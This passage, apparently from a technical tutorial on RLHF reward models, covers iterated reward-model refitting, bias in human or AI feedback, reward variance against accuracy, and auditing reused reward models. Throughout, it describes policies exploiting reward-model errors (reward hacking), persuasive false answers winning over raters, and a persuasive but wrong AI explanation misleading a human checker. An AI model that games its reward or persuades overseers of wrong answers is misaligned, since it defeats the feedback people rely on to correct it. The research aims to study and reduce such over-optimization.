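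In the three-response example, only 2% of pairs from the reference policy compare C with another response. After policy optimization at β = 1, 43% of pairs do. The optimized policy exploits the reward model's error on C by producing C more often, which supplies the comparisons needed to correct that error.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of refitting the reward model, using a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters compared responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human judges. The reward models trained on these comparisons had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the larger model's score for the policy became negative once the KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergences.

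Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, perhaps partly because it gave the reward model more data. But using only the newest labels also did much better than a single round, with no more data per fit, so the source of the labels mattered as well as their number. The three-response example suggests another advantage of pooling. Once a refit reward model has made C rare, the next round contains few examples of C, so a model fitted only to the new labels could overrate C again.

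Refitting reduced over-optimization without eliminating it, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy in every round was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, its average score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. An improved reward model may not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit an earlier one.

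Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested the idea on a larger language model, Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. They compared four approaches:

- The offline method collected all its labels on responses from the original policy.
- The periodic method retrained the reward model and policy from scratch after every 25,600 new labels.
- The online method updated both after every 64 labels.
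- The exploring method also sampled 16 responses to each prompt and requested a label for the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model disagreed most.

All three refitting methods did much better than the offline one. The exploring method did best, needing fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. This tenfold gain includes the effect of choosing informative pairs, so it overstates what refitting achieves alone. Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold gain with a million labels, but they extrapolated that figure from fitted curves.

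Frequent refitting alone didn't make training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which is otherwise the predicted probability that a response wins, minus one half. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy gave worse results.

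*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) aims to refit the reward model with fewer resources. Its method makes lightweight updates during policy optimization, using feedback from the current policy.

### Where the outer feedback comes from

Bilevel training and refitting both depend on the outer measure being right. If that measure is r* + b instead of r*, the gradient becomes

(1/β)·Cov(r*, ∇r̂) + (1/β)·Cov(b, ∇r̂)

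A bias that favours some responses over others therefore goes straight into the reward model, and from there into the policy.

Fresh human judgement can correct errors that people recognize. But if C is a persuasive false answer and raters give it 2 instead of −5, the gradient on C's score at β = 1 changes from −1.23 to +0.27, so training makes C even more common. The gradient becomes positive once raters score C above 0.73, the average score of the policy's other responses. More labels don't help if every rater makes the same mistake. When raters give numerical scores, random errors that average to zero for each response do less harm, because the gradient is still right on average.

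Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses get more complex. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation. This could make hard comparisons manageable, but if an explanation is persuasive and wrong, the person could adopt the AI system's error.

Persuasive writing has much less effect on the score when a program can check the answer, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running code against tests. But a lucky guess with faulty reasoning then gets the same score as a sound solution, and so does code with a bug that the tests miss. The outer measure also covers only such checkable tasks, so it can't show whether the reward model scores advice or creative writing suitably.

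If checking a response takes little time or compute, developers can train the policy directly on the results and don't need a learned reward. A learned reward is more useful if checks are slow or almost every attempt fails. For example, if only one response in 1,000 is correct, a pass-or-fail reward has a variance of about 0.001, and low variance slows policy optimization. A reward model that gave partial credit for useful steps could distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones, but its errors might lead the policy away from correct answers.

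A second reward model can easily label any number of responses, but it passes on all its errors. If it also overrates C, its labels won't train the first model to lower C's score. The policy and the first reward model are both adapting to it, so a flaw that rarely affected the second model's ordinary test results can become important.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one such flaw. An implicit reward model calculates its score from the probabilities a language model gives to a response, while an explicit one adds a separate output for the score. The researchers trained both types on the same data with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models relied more on particular words and were less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. On mathematics and code, they matched or outperformed the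 explicit models. An implicit model used as the outer measure could therefore teach another reward model to favour certain wording.

A larger second model trained on separate human data may still correct many errors in a small one. Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. both used such a model to provide labels, so their results are evidence that refitting brings a policy closer to what the larger model rates highly. But the same model also graded the final policies, so the experiments can't show whether the larger model's own errors became worse during training.

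### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Razin, Wang and colleagues also prove that the ranking of two reward models can reverse when the policy changes. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that sometimes gives the first response but almost never gives the second will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes gives the second response but almost never gives the first. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which is a simplification of real language models.

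Razin and colleagues also tested how the source of the comparisons affects a reward model. They trained five models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and replaced the responses for some prompts with pairs from a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Another reward model provided all the labels and served as the true reward. The table gives each model's reward variance over the policy's responses and its accuracy on two kinds of pairs.

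| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Training entirely on the policy's responses doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those responses by 7.3 points, but lowered accuracy on other responses by 13.2 points. A mixture with 75% of its responses from the policy kept nearly all the gain and lowered accuracy on other responses by only 3 points. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but less accurate on the policy's responses tended to train the policy poorly and cause reward hacking.

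After one pass of policy optimization, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy over both kinds of pairs. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. The comparison covers only a few reward models, including one that the researchers deliberately made perfectly accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful. With longer training, inaccurate models were more likely to stop improving the policy or to make it worse.

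In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models of up to 3 billion parameters. The reward model that produced the highest true reward varied from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score gave rewards with the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it did not produce the highest true reward because it was inaccurate.

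An error in the reward model can even help training. Suppose a policy gives an excellent response worth 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gives a mediocre one worth 0.8. By the earlier slope formula, training on the true rewards starts at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the rate is about 0.01, five times as fast. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that some reward errors help in this way, by keeping the policy from stalling on mediocre responses, while others are harmless or harmful. They developed measures that account for how harmful each error is, which usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ranking accuracy did but left part of the variation unexplained.

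Reinforcement learning has an older version of this idea. Singh, Lewis and Barto distinguished the designer's goal from the reward that an agent maximizes, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adopts the same distinction. The optimal-reward problem, which Sorg, Singh and Lewis studied in 2010, is to find the reward that leads the agent to best serve the designer's goal. If the agent could find the best policy for any reward, the designer could use the goal itself as the reward. But *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that an agent with limited reasoning may do better at the task with a different reward.

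Suppose a robot plans only two steps ahead and can collect either 1 unit of fuel nearby or 10 units five steps away. If its reward is the fuel it collects, it takes the nearby unit because its plans don't reach the larger supply. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the larger supply, a two-step plan in that direction earns 2, so the robot goes that way and eventually collects the 10 units. A robot that could plan five steps ahead wouldn't need the extra reward. Sorg and colleagues also used gradients to search for such rewards, an early form of bilevel reward learning.

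In the earlier route examples, wrong predictions helped because a straight line couldn't fit the costs. In the robot example, the limitation is in the planner instead. Policy optimization is similarly limited because it takes a finite number of small steps from a particular starting policy.

### Reusing and auditing a reward model

A reward that works for one optimizer may fail with another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a designer's reward is only evidence of what the designer wants, and its meaning depends on the situations the designer had in mind. The paper's method infers which objectives could explain the reward in those situations, then plans cautiously in new ones. For a reward model trained on its policy's results, the relevant situation includes the prompts, the reference policy, β and the amount of training.

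Suppose training stops when C's score reaches 0, which is low enough at β = 1 to keep C's probability near 0.5%. Another developer then uses the same reward model and β with a reference policy that gives A and B a quarter of the time each and C half the time. The trained policy gives C 35% of the time, for a true reward of −1.27. With the correct score of −5 for C, it would have been 0.71. The same error in C's score did almost no harm to the first policy, because that policy rarely gave C.

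Before reusing a reward model, a developer should therefore sample responses from the new policy and measure the reward model's accuracy and variance on them. The developer should repeat the accuracy test during training as the responses change. If the developer plans from the start to reuse the model, adding an ordinary comparison loss on a broad set of responses can keep its scores closer to the truth, like the mixed loss for travel times. The added loss helps only with the kinds of responses that the comparisons cover.

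An auditor who reads the scores as a statement of values can also reach the wrong conclusion. In the example, the model gives C the same score as A, although C is much worse, because a lower score for C would barely have changed the original policy. The auditor therefore has to examine the policy that the reward model produces under the intended settings, and judge its responses with a measure that wasn't used to train the policy or the reward model.
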